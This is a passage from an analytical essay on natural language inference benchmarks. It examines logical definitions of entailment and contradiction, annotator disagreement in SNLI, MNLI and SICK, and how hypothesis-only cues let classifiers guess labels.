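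Blanck and colleagues similarly assume that a pair can be an entailment or a contradiction only if its premise is possible. They call this the existential import reading, though "possible-premise reading" describes it more directly.

| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | p → h | p → ¬h | neither, which is impossible |
| Strict | □(p → h) | □(p → ¬h) | ◇(p ∧ h) and ◇(p ∧ ¬h) |
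| Possible-premise | ◇p and □(p → h) | ◇p and □(p → ¬h) | p is impossible, or ◇(p ∧ h) and ◇(p ∧ ¬h) |

On the possible-premise reading, no pair can be both an entailment and a contradiction. The premise of such a pair would be true in some possible situation, and in that situation the hypothesis would have to be both true and false. The neutral pairs are exactly those that are neither. Of the three readings, only this one gives every pair exactly one label.

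Researchers easily overlook the assumption that every premise could be true. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) uses the strict definitions for statements about clinical trials and describes the three categories as mutually exclusive. They are exclusive only under that assumption, and a trial report with inconsistent figures would violate it.

Oddly, the possible-premise reading makes an impossible sentence neutral towards everything, even itself. Tian and colleagues (2021) prevented the overlap between entailment and contradiction in another way, by giving a fourth label, "Paradox", to premises that imply both a sentence and its negation. Smiley (1998), in *Consequence, conceptions of*, describes a perennial controversy that includes whether an impossible premise implies anything.

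The choice between the strict and possible-premise readings doesn't affect SNLI's labels, because the premises are photo captions and an accurate caption describes something possible. Feng and Hunter found no self-contradictory premise in a random sample of 1,000 pairs from a version of SNLI. When the premise is possible, the extra condition ◇p is met, so both readings give the pair the same label. A model that learns only from such pairs therefore has no evidence about which reading to adopt.

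The formulas also leave open how strict the labels are. Blanck and colleagues do not say which situations □ covers, but they think it reasonable to include only those similar enough to the real world, because the workers could use their knowledge of it. That restriction accounts for the burning car example. But if □ covered only situations in which nothing but rain wets the streets, wet streets would "entail" rain too. So even a model that followed these rules perfectly might have learned something looser than strict entailment.

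### Testing the readings on a trained model

Blanck and colleagues tested which reading a model trained on SNLI follows. They recombined sentences from pairs whose labels they knew and checked the model's answers against rules that hold on one reading or the other.

Some recombinations only swap the premise and hypothesis, but others require chains of three sentences. To build these chains, they used SNLI hypotheses as new premises and had LLMs write an entailed, a contradictory and a neutral hypothesis for each, with a prompt close to SNLI's original instructions. If an original premise entails its SNLI hypothesis, and that hypothesis entails a new sentence, the original premise should entail the new sentence.

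The model was a variant of RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and on sentences that the LLM DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Its macro F1, which gives the three labels equal weight, was about 91 out of 100 on SNLI's test set and 92 on the generated one. The main results include only cases where the model labelled the source pairs correctly, because an inconsistency would otherwise be hard to interpret.

| Source pairs | Pair tested | Entailment (%) | Contradiction (%) | Neutral (%) |
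|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption contradicts hypothesis | hypothesis, then caption | 0.4 | 79.5 | 20.1 |
| Caption entails hypothesis | hypothesis, then caption | 8.4 | 2.4 | 89.1 |
| Caption neutral towards hypothesis | hypothesis, then caption | 12.8 | 8.7 | 78.5 |
| Caption entails hypothesis, which entails new sentence | caption, then new sentence | 96.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Caption entails hypothesis, which contradicts new sentence | caption, then new sentence | 0.7 | 98.3 | 1.0 |
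| Caption entails hypothesis, which contradicts new sentence | new sentence, then caption | 0.1 | 74.3 | 25.5 |

The reversed contradictions in the first row are central to the comparison. On the strict reading, a contradiction always remains a contradiction when its sentences are swapped, and the model's answers fit this rule in 79.5% of 3,023 cases. On the possible-premise reading, a reversed contradiction is not always a contradiction, but it is never an entailment, and the answers fit that rule in 99.6% of cases. In the last row, the strict reading again predicts contradiction (74.3% agreement), while the possible-premise reading rules out only entailment (99.9%). Blanck and colleagues conclude that the possible-premise reading is more compatible with the model's answers, although they can't fully separate the two readings.

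### Why the results do not favour either reading

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the prediction "contradiction" allows only one label, while "not entailment" allows two, contradiction and neutral. A model that picked among the three labels at random would satisfy the first prediction a third of the time and the second two thirds of the time.

The two readings disagree about a reversed contradiction only if the original hypothesis is impossible. Suppose that p contradicts h. Then no possible situation makes both true, whichever comes first. On the strict reading, this is enough for h to contradict p. The possible-premise reading also requires h to be possible, because h is now the premise. If h is possible, then h contradicts p on both readings. It also does not entail p on either reading, because p is not true in any possible situation where h is true.

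Blanck and colleagues describe neutral as the correct label for the reversed pairs under the possible-premise reading, but by their own table of derived rules it is correct only when the hypothesis is impossible. The neutral answers therefore support their reading only if some 600 hypotheses describe impossible situations. SNLI's hypotheses are sentences like "The man is sleeping", which is plainly possible. If the 600 hypotheses are possible too, the neutral answers depart from both readings, and both would predict the 99.6% agreement.

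Their own inspection suggests a more ordinary cause, which is wording that refers back to the other sentence. They examined 50 reversed pairs that the model had labelled neutral and found such wording in 25. In the original order, for example, a caption introduces "a man" and the hypothesis says something about "the man". After the swap, "the man" comes first, and a reader may well take "a man" to be somebody else. Only 8 of 50 reversed pairs that the model still labelled contradictions had this problem. If the two samples are representative, the model answered neutral on roughly 44% of the pairs with this problem and 13% of the others. In 7 of the 50 neutral cases, the sentences could be read as neutral in both directions, so the original label was doubtful.

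The results also depend on the extra training data. When Blanck and colleagues replaced sentences from DeepSeek-R1 with sentences from Llama 3.3, the share of reversed contradictions that kept their label rose from 79.5% to 87.3%, even though the reversed pairs contain only SNLI sentences. Some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. Either way, the lower figure can't be a direct measure of the idea of contradiction in SNLI.

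The errors in another row of the table are harder to excuse. When a caption is neutral towards a hypothesis, the two can be true together, so the hypothesis cannot contradict the caption. The model predicted a contradiction in 8.7% of 2,800 such cases. Blanck and colleagues do not count these against the possible-premise reading, because under that reading the rule can fail when the caption is impossible. But they had argued that captions are always possible, and if the caption is possible, a contradiction is wrong under both readings. Some of these cases may again be due to references that change with the order of the sentences. The others are mistakes about what can be true together.

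The experiment does show that the model's labels are quite consistent with one another. The model rarely broke the chain rules, which merely probable inferences can break. When it labeled a pair a contradiction, it almost never labeled the reversed pair an entailment, as the lottery example would allow. This is only modest evidence against the idea that the model tracks just how likely the hypothesis is, because photo captions contain few cases like the penguin and lottery examples, and a model that tracked likelihood might have given much the same answers.

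The human labels were not perfectly consistent either. Two of the researchers labelled 100 of the generated and recombined pairs without seeing the expected answers, and for 9 pairs their agreed label conflicted with what the source labels implied or what the LLM had intended. For the premise that a man is teaching his granddaughter to swim, the LLM had written "A grandfather is instructing a girl on swimming techniques" as a neutral hypothesis, but both researchers labelled it entailment.

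### The assumption that both sentences report one event

The trouble with "the man" and "a man" is part of a larger problem that Bowman and colleagues discussed when they introduced SNLI. Their example raises the question of whether "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean".

Suppose two sentences each report that a boat sank, but in different oceans. Read separately, they do not contradict each other, because each means only that at least one boat sank in the ocean it mentions. Two boats could have sunk, so both sentences could be true, and since the first does not guarantee the second, the pair is neutral. If both sentences are assumed to describe the same sinking, the pair is a contradiction, because one boat can't sink in both oceans at once. The words and the definition of contradiction are the same in both cases, so the label depends on an assumption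 that neither sentence states.

Bowman and colleagues found that it doesn't work for annotators either to always assume that two sentences describe the same event or to never assume it. If they never assume it, they will find contradictions only between sweeping general statements, such as a claim that no boat has ever sunk in the Pacific and a report that one has. If they always assume it, unrelated sentences will contradict each other. "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event is both an appointment and a lunch. Entailment has the same problem, since "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if "the city" means New York.

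For news text, de Marneffe and colleagues let annotators use their judgement and told them to assume that matching descriptions refer to the same thing unless there is clear evidence against it. President Kennedy was assassinated only once, so a report that it happened in Texas contradicts a report that it happened in Washington. A report that five Iraqi soldiers were killed near Beiji on a Friday does not contradict a report that three were killed near Adhaim on the Saturday, because such attacks were common enough at the time that the reports could describe different attacks. Annotators cannot label these pairs by logic alone, because they have to know how often such events happen.

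SNLI addressed this by having workers describe the same photograph as the caption. This gives both sentences a common scene, so a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment isn't paired with one about a sandwich. Bowman and colleagues admitted that this only reduces the problem. Given "A dog is lying in the grass", a worker could reasonably take this dog to be the photo's main subject, assume there is probably no other dog in view, and write a contradiction about what "the dog" is doing. If the photo contains a second dog, both sentences could be true.

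Sentences in the SICK corpus also derive from captions, but its annotators received no guidance on whether two sentences describe the same scene or people. *Correcting Contradictions*, by Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, found 611 pairs, about 6% of the corpus, that were labeled a contradiction in only one direction. In 603 of these, the label for the opposite direction was neutral, the same pattern that the RoBERTa model showed on reversed pairs. The researchers attributed most of the confusion to the word "a". For example, one sentence has a fearful little boy on a climbing wall, the other has a fearful little boy on the ground, and nothing indicates that it is the same boy. LLMs have this problem too, and in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), 49 of 495 contradictions were one-sided.

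Kalouli and colleagues corrected the pairs by assuming a common event wherever the sentences were simple and close enough in meaning, which they called a "hard compromise". The 2023 guidelines for the whole corpus still leave much to judgement. Under them, "A woman is walking" contradicts "A man is walking", because annotators should imagine a single walker. "A woman is walking" is neutral towards "A woman is dancing", because she might do both. "The man is fasting" contradicts "The man is eating".

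Other datasets follow a different convention. Under the guidelines for the Hebrew data in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), annotators should label a pair neutral rather than guess when it is truly unclear whom or what a sentence refers to. The same judgement about whether two sentences can both be true can therefore lead to different labels in different datasets.

SNLI's labels could still record strict contradiction if every pair had the added premise that both sentences describe the same scene and, usually, the same people in it. A fine-tuned encoder can learn this convention from its training pairs, but a prompted LLM has to guess it, and the question Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked their LLMs does not mention a shared scene. An LLM that answers "neutral" to a pair like the one about boats may have learned contradiction but interpreted the sentences as describing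 different boats.

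## How human judgement fixes the right answer

Annotators have to decide much more than whether two sentences refer to the same object or event. The gold label of an SNLI or MNLI test item is the majority vote of five people, and nobody has to prove that the hypothesis follows from the premise.

A benchmark can use proofs so that no person has to judge the answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* presents ProofGrid, in which models write and repair proofs in a small formal language and a program checks each step. But ProofGrid's problems are formulas with no subject matter. In a test written in English, someone has to decide what the sentences mean, and NLI researchers have mostly left this to ordinary readers.

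### A definition based on readers

Dagan and colleagues, who organised the first PASCAL challenge, defined entailment by human judgement. Under their definition, a premise entails a hypothesis if a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true, given a common understanding of language and common background knowledge. They called the definition "clearly not mature yet" (quoted in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) and expected others to refine it.

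This relation is looser than strict entailment in some ways and narrower in others. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, give the example of "There are Algerians in Paris" and "There are Algerians in France". Readers immediately infer the second sentence from the first, but the inference isn't strictly valid, because Paris could come to belong to another country. The relation is narrower in cases like a difficult theorem, which follows strictly from a few axioms but which hardly anyone would infer from reading them.

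Korman and colleagues also found cases that the definition gets wrong. Someone who reads that Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath would not infer that he is free of ablutophobia, the extreme fear of bathing, because the thought would not occur to them, yet the premise supports that conclusion. Someone who reads that John entered a raffle with a million tickets would infer that he most probably lost, although the premise leaves open who won. Their revised definition asks whether a typical reader *would be justified* in inferring the hypothesis, and it drops the reference to probability.

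If entailment consists in what typical readers would be justified in inferring, they can be wrong about it, and a vote is only evidence of the right answer. They couldn't be wrong if entailment were simply whatever they infer.

Korman and colleagues add that the answer depends on who is reading, so they define entailment relative to a group of readers. A chemist can infer "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" from "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green", but most people don't know that the two names refer to the same compound. For SNLI and MNLI, the group of readers is the crowd workers who wrote and labelled the pairs.

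### Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch against Manning

Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch objected almost immediately, arguing in 2005 that the reader-based definition had to be more precise. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, the three wanted to limit how much world knowledge could count and to have annotators distinguish entailment from conversational and conventional implicature. The step from "some" to "not all" is a conversational implicature. A conventional implicature comes from a particular word, as when the "but" in "poor but honest" suggests a contrast that "and" would not.

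Korman and colleagues discuss a pair from the first PASCAL challenge. The premise describes Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent sovereign state, and the hypothesis is that its national language is Arabic. The official answer is that the hypothesis follows, but to reach it a reader needs to know that countries usually have a national language and that in an Arab state it tends to be Arabic. A model that gets this pair wrong may simply lack that knowledge. If the dataset marked pairs that require background knowledge, researchers could tell such a failure from a failure of logic.

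Manning replied in 2006 that researchers should not prescribe which inferences a context allows. He argued that an annotation task should feel natural to untrained people, and that language technology should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. The abstract of his talk *Robust Textual Inference*, from the same year, describes the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense that requires. This approach makes sense for a search engine. If someone asks whether John bought a book, the engine should find "John bought a novel yesterday", regardless of which theory of meaning explains the inference.

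The two sides did agree that "inference" was a better name for the task than "entailment", because the task had moved away from what formal semanticists mean by entailment. This makes it harder to treat a benchmark score as evidence about entailment in that sense.

The field never formally settled the question, but in practice it followed Manning. The instructions for SNLI and MNLI are short and informal, and little has changed since. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) includes guidelines that define entailment as a hypothesis that is "definitely true given the premise", without specifying which background knowledge an annotator may use.

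Manning's position was probably the better one for building useful software. But premise 1 is that the labels record entailment and contradiction, and checking this requires the distinctions that Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch asked for.

### How far readers agree

If a typical reader's judgement fixes the right answer, readers need to agree. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, MNLI and the second PASCAL challenge, and showed each pair to 50 workers. The workers rated how likely the hypothesis was on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few ratings left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

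They reasoned that the ratings of a pair should form a single bell curve around the true answer if people differ only through carelessness or small differences in confidence, and should have two peaks if readers split into two groups. For each pair, they fitted a single curve and a combination of several curves to most of the ratings, then compared how well each predicted ten ratings they had held back. For most pairs, one peak was enough. About 20% had a second peak with more than a fifth of the total weight, and where the two methods differed, the combination usually predicted the held-back ratings better. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

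In a follow-up experiment, readers agreed less when they knew more about the situation, the opposite of what one would expect. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 when they compared two single words, 0.41 when they saw the words in sentences and 0.56 when the premise was a whole paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski point out that long texts are more tiring to judge, which might explain part of the rise.

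They also fine-tuned BERT on each dataset, leaving out the pairs they had collected new ratings for. BERT predicted the original labels of those pairs better than the majority vote of the new raters did, by 82% to 71% on MNLI and 89% to 79% on SNLI. The exact gap means little, because the samples are small and the researchers had to cut the slider into three equal parts to get labels from it. A natural explanation for BERT's advantage is that fine-tuning could have taught it what the original workers meant by each label, or how they tended to write when asked for a sentence to fit it.

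Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, kept the usual three labels and collected 100 votes per item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes about 3,100 items from the SNLI and MNLI development sets, all chosen because only three of the original five votes had agreed. They screened workers with easy items, then mixed in more to catch those who had stopped paying attention. The new majority differed from the gold label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

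These rates apply only to the most disputed 15% or so of each set. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the whole SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MNLI one. If none of the other labels would change, a system that always gave the larger crowd's answer would score about 96% on SNLI and 95% on MNLI.

The encoders' accuracy fell from about 90% on the items people agreed on most to about 50% on those they agreed on least. The researchers concluded that a model can do little more than guess the majority opinion on the most disputed items, and they questioned whether trying to improve accuracy on these items is worthwhile. Their human baseline suggests that this goes too far. A separate crowd of 100 people labelled 200 of the disputed items from each set, and its majority answer matched the first crowd's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. The best encoder, the larger RoBERTa,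 scored 79% and 64%. Most disputed items therefore have a majority answer that a new group of people will reproduce, and the encoders of 2020 often got it wrong.

Annotators can disagree even when they have detailed instructions. In *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Buis and colleagues (2019) gave detailed guidelines to 12 graduate students in computer science and linguistics. The students labelled 224 pairs from SICK in both directions, with three students per direction, and wrote down their reasons. They were asked to imagine the first sentence as the caption of a picture and to treat it as everything they knew about the scene. They agreed with each other 73% of the time, and their labels differed from the published ones in 17% of cases. Some of the trouble came from the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. For example, a sentence about two sumo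 fighters paired with one about a man riding a water toy was labelled "contradiction" because "the subjects and activities are completely different".

### Error, ambiguity and difference of standard

The sumo label is an error because the guidelines made such pairs neutral, but annotators can also disagree without anyone making an error. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) lists ten sources of disagreement and groups them under uncertainty about what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines, and annotator behaviour. For premise 1, it matters most whether annotators made mistakes, understood the sentences differently, or required different amounts of support before choosing "entailment".

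Annotators' mistakes can be hard to recognise. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an attempt to collect labels for sentences in which the reader has to supply a missing activity, as in "she started the book". The attempt failed because people disagreed too much, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario. Someone who chooses "entailment" because they failed to think of a counterexample has made a mistake by their own standard, but from the label alone they seem to have accepted a merely probable inference.

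With ambiguity, the label is settled once the meaning is. Kalouli and colleagues gave three students the premise "A man is talking on the phone" and the hypothesis "A man is making a phone call", and got three different labels. If making a call means having dialled, the pair is neutral, because the other person may have rung him. If it means being on a call, the pair is an entailment. (The third student thought that making a call rules out already talking.)

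Annotators who understand the sentences in the same way can still apply different standards when they label them. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) includes a profile of one annotator who chooses "entailment" only for clear paraphrases, restatements and logical consequences, and "neutral" for anything that requires more than the text directly supports. A colleague with a looser standard could agree on what a pair of sentences means and still label it differently every time. A majority vote would only show which standard was more common in the group, because neither annotator has made a mistake.

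Researchers have tried to separate these causes by asking annotators for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had annotators explain each label and later judge whether the explanations were valid, so that a label can count as an error if the annotator who chose it no longer defends it. Without such explanations, researchers have to guess why annotators disagreed, and can easily guess wrong. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) discusses a ChaosNLI pair whose premise is that technological advances "generally" come in waves, and whose hypothesis is that advances in electronics do. It traces the disagreement to different views of how electronics relates to technology, which may be part of the cause. But "generally" allows exceptions, so even someone who is certain that electronics is technology should choose "neutral" by the strict definition. The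 majority chose "entailment", probably because they thought "generally" was enough to support the hypothesis.

Four ChaosNLI pairs, with the votes of 100 people each, show how the standard moves around. By the strict definition, all four are neutral.

| Premise (shortened) | Hypothesis (shortened) | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones. | A woman is listening to music. | 7 | 93 | 0 |
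| He saw Adrin's hands cocking back a pair of pistols. | He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire. | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Technological advances generally come in waves. | Advances in electronics come in waves. | 82 | 17 | 1 |
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute attached. | The person is falling to safety with the parachute. | 50 | 50 | 0 |

People did not infer music from the headphones, which might have been playing a podcast or nothing, but they did infer from the cocked pistols that Adrin intended to shoot, although Adrin might have been bluffing. Perhaps the pistols are stronger evidence than the headphones, and the crowd's threshold lies somewhere in between. If so, the label "entailment" means roughly "likely enough that few people would object", which is close to what Dagan and colleagues wrote. The original annotators had put the threshold elsewhere, with gold labels of "entailment"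 for the headphones and "neutral" for the pistols, each decided by three votes to two.

### What speakers suggest

Ordinary readers tend to accept implicatures that logicians don't count as entailments. "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" would still be true if all of them had survived. Readers nevertheless infer that some died, because otherwise the writer would have said "all". Korman and colleagues count this inference as textual entailment and see that result as an advantage of the reader-based definition.

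Human judgement can also reject an inference that is strictly valid. Korman and colleagues cite the guidelines of the fifth PASCAL-style challenge, under which a report that 30 people were killed in a train accident does not entail that 27 people died in one. Strictly it does, because there can't be 30 deaths without 27 deaths. The guidelines presumably follow the natural reading of "27" as "exactly 27". A model that applied strict entailment correctly would be marked wrong on this example.

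In 2020 Jeretic and colleagues built IMPPRES to test what models learn about such cases. It has more than 25,000 generated pairs. Each implicature pair has both a logical label and a pragmatic label, which is the one an ordinary listener would be expected to give. For a pair with "some" in the premise and "not all" in the hypothesis, the logical label is "neutral" and the pragmatic label is "entailment". A BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI reliably gave the pragmatic answer, although MNLI appears to contain very few pairs of this type. So the model had generalized beyond the pairs it was trained on, and in this case it had not learned strict entailment.

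### Questions, fragments and possible liars

MNLI also contains premises for which the strict definition gives no sensible answer. One is the question about matching programs, since a question cannot be true or false. Gubelmann and colleagues trace such premises to the design of the corpus. Its makers wanted the full variety of American English, so they took passages with little filtering and kept ungrammatical and incomplete ones. The workers then had to write hypotheses for whatever passages they were shown. Gubelmann and colleagues add that the workers had an incentive to produce many examples quickly.

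A reader can still infer things from a question. Someone who asks about matching programs presumably believes there might be some and wants to know. That may be enough for a label under the definition by Dagan and colleagues, so these premises are defective by the strict standard but not obviously by the ordinary one. To handle this problem, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski told raters to assume that the first sentence "is true, describes a real scenario, or expresses an opinion", and gave them a box to tick if a sentence made no sense.

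The pair about the speaker with "no proofs" is similar. Strictly, it is neutral, since the speaker may have lied. But the premise is a rhetorical question, and any normal reader takes it as an honest admission that the speaker has no proof. This contradicts the hypothesis that the speaker has always had the proof. The worker who wrote the hypothesis assumed, as people usually do, that the speaker meant what they said. A logician would accept the contradiction label if "the speaker is sincere" were added to the premise.

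### Two conclusions about premise 1

Some conclude from this that an NLI benchmark measures agreement with ordinary readers, however well or badly they reason. A model could then gain points by copying the annotators' mistakes and lose points by reasoning more carefully than they did. Copying mistakes is a real possibility for an encoder, because fine-tuning rewards it for matching the workers' labels, right or wrong. With a prompted LLM, the concern is more often that it will interpret "entail" strictly, answer "neutral" to the pistols example and lose the point.

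But copied mistakes can't explain most of a high score, because careful readers, careless readers and logicians agree on the great majority of pairs. They would all say, for example, that a woman on a beach with her feet in the water is outdoors. Premise 1 is therefore roughly true of SNLI and MNLI, with exceptions at the border between entailment and neutral. Those exceptions probably amount to more than the 4% or 5% of labels that a larger crowd would overturn, since the larger crowd often judges loosely too. Systems that score around 90% differ by only a few points, so a comparison between two of them may depend on these pairs.

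Others, following Manning, hold that ordinary inference was always the right target and that formal logic is the wrong standard for it. This saves premise 1 only by changing its meaning. The labels then record what readers would infer, so a high score can show at most that a model has learned which inferences readers would make, not that it has learned entailment in the logician's sense.

The position must also allow for people being wrong. Most of us make mistakes with syllogisms, and an invalid syllogism doesn't become valid because a majority accepts it. The revision by Korman and colleagues allows for such mistakes, which means that the vote can be wrong. This seems the most sensible way to treat a gold label. Ninety-four votes out of 100 are good evidence of what a reader is entitled to conclude about Adrin and his pistols, provided that "entitled" has its everyday meaning, but 50 votes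 out of 100 are not evidence for either label.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski propose dropping the single label and scoring models on how well they predict the whole spread of human answers. Nie, Zhou and Bansal recommend the same, but the encoders they tested did badly. On the disputed MNLI items, the models' probabilities were no closer to the human votes than a flat one third for each label. Such a score would suit Manning's target well. It would be a worse test of whether a model has the concept of entailment, because predicting that 17 people in 100 will answer "neutral" requires information about people's habits as well as about what follows from what.

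## Cues that give away the label

Premise 2 of the argument from accuracy fails if a system can easily score well without inference, even when the labels in SNLI and MNLI are mostly right. In 2018 two research groups showed that a classifier can find the correct labels for much of both datasets without seeing the examples' premises.

### How the cues arise

One SNLI caption reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For a sentence that is definitely true given the caption, the annotator wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For one that might be true, the annotator kept the woman and her sticks and added a motive, "to help provide for her family". For one that is definitely false, the annotator wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

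Someone who had never seen the caption could probably match these three sentences to their labels. A vague count suggests entailment because it is safe to call true, a motive suggests neutral because a caption rarely confirms one, and "not" suggests contradiction because it is the quickest way to deny something. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) suggests that the workers fell into such habits because these patterns let them write quickly.

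Workers wrote entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument" or "beach" with "outdoors". They wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a reason, a purpose or an adjective such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite". For contradictions, they used "nobody" or "no", or said the person was sleeping, which rules out nearly everything that people do in photographs. Cats are also common in contradictions, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

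The sample answers in SNLI's instructions, which included "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick", may have encouraged this. Bowman and colleagues warned workers against reusing one sentence for many captions after seeing a few cases of it, but a worker could follow that rule and still write every sentence in the same way.

The bamboo sentences are reasonable examples of their three categories, but when thousands of workers follow the same writing habits, the wording becomes a cue to the label.

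### Guessing without the premise

To measure how well a hypothesis's wording predicts its label, researchers train a classifier, called a hypothesis-only model, on labelled hypotheses without their premises, then test it on new hypotheses in the same way. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items, 53.9% of MNLI's matched half and 52.3% of its mismatched half. Always choosing the most common label gets about 35%.

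To find the words responsible, they scored each word's association with each label by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) ÷ (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. A word that is equally common under all three labels scores zero. A word that occurs only in contradictions, which make up a third of the data, has a ratio of 3, the highest possible. A word that occurs only once in the corpus would also have this ratio, so the researchers first added 100 to every count. Such a word then has counts of 101, 100 and 100, and its score is almost zero.

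Even the highest-scoring words are fairly rare. None of the five words most closely tied to contradiction occurs in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, or 7.6% of MNLI's, so fastText must have combined many small cues. Length is another cue in SNLI. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, presumably because added details make them longer, and about half of those with five words or fewer are entailments.

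In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural hypothesis-only model on each of ten datasets. The MNLI scores below are from the matched development set, and the other scores are from test sets.

| Dataset | Pairs (approx.) | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
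| SNLI | 570,000 | workers, on request | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MNLI | 433,000 | workers, on request | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | 150,000 | templates | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | automatic word replacement | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | automatic generation | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | 25,000 | science questions | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| SICK | 10,000 | rule-based editing | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | 10,000 | other photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |
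| ADD-1 | 5,000 | adding or removing an adjective | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | 3,400 | replacing a pronoun | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The model did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets, and the relative gains were largest on the two whose hypotheses people wrote on request. The other four may also contain cues, because they are the four smallest datasets and the model may have had too few examples to learn from. The same uncertainty applies to the ANLI results in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020), where hypothesis-only models scored at chance but had small training sets.

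The cues in the other datasets vary. In FN+, automatic word replacement produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations", so bad grammar became a sign that the hypothesis did not follow. In SPR, many hypotheses state that something was sentient. A reader can guess that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false without seeing any premise, and the hypothesis-only model beat the best published system (80.6%), which used both sentences. Knowledge about experts and campaigns seems a more legitimate basis for a label than knowing that workers often write about sleeping, but neither requires inference from the premise.

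Newer models can use SNLI's cues just as easily. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact encoder, on SNLI twice. It reached 89.4% accuracy with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training data, always in examples labeled contradiction.

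An accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% is poor evidence of inference, because a system could reach it with or without using cues that correlate with the label. Román Jaimes infers that any score in this range probably comes from such correlations, but that goes too far, because a weak system that never used a cue could also score 50%.

### How far hypothesis cues can take a system

Suppose that a share q of the hypotheses give their labels away completely and the rest reveal nothing. A hypothesis-only model gets the first group right and guesses the rest, with one chance in three:

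accuracy = q + (1 − q) ÷ 3, so q = (3 × accuracy − 1) ÷ 2.

An accuracy of 67% on SNLI implies that q is about 0.51, and 53% on MNLI implies about 0.30. Real cues vary in strength, so one couldn't pick out the 51% of SNLI items by hand. The figures also depend on the classifier. A fine-tuned BERT reaches 72% on SNLI without premises, which raises the estimate of q to 0.58, and a better model might raise it further.

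This counts against premise 2, but hypothesis cues alone cannot explain why fine-tuned encoders score around 90%. If hypotheses give away 51% of SNLI's labels, a system with 90% accuracy must get about 80% of the remaining items right, because 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.80 ≈ 0.90. The corresponding figure for MNLI is about 86%.

Gururangan and colleagues called a test item "easy" if fastText had labelled it correctly without the premise and "hard" if it had not. They then took three of the best networks of the time, each trained on the full training data with premises, and tested them on both groups.

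| Network | SNLI, all (%) | SNLI, hard (%) | SNLI, easy (%) | MNLI matched, all (%) | MNLI matched, hard (%) | MNLI matched, easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 69.4 | 92.4 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 85.3 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 71.3 | 92.6 | 74.1 | 59.3 | 86.2 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 72.7 | 93.4 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 87.6 |

The researchers concluded that the field had overestimated these models and that most of the models' success came from the easy items. The second claim is true, but it is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because easy items make up 67% of SNLI's test set and DIIN got about 72% of its correct answers from them. Better evidence is that DIIN's accuracy was about 14 points lower on the hard items than on the full test set.

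The simple formula fits the SNLI results well. Under its assumptions, the hard items are a random selection of those without cues. If the three networks were right on every item with a cue, their overall scores imply accuracies of 69.1%, 71.3% and 72.7% on the rest, almost exactly their accuracies on the hard items. On MNLI, the same calculation gives accuracies about three or four points too high, perhaps because some of the hard hypotheses contain a word that points to the wrong label.

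These scores are consistent with a network that used cues wherever it could and did moderately well elsewhere, but also with one that ignored the cues, if the easy items happened to be easier inferences too. The networks scored about twice what guessing would give on hard items, so they were getting a good deal of information from the premise. If they did no inference at all, they must have used cues that involve both sentences.

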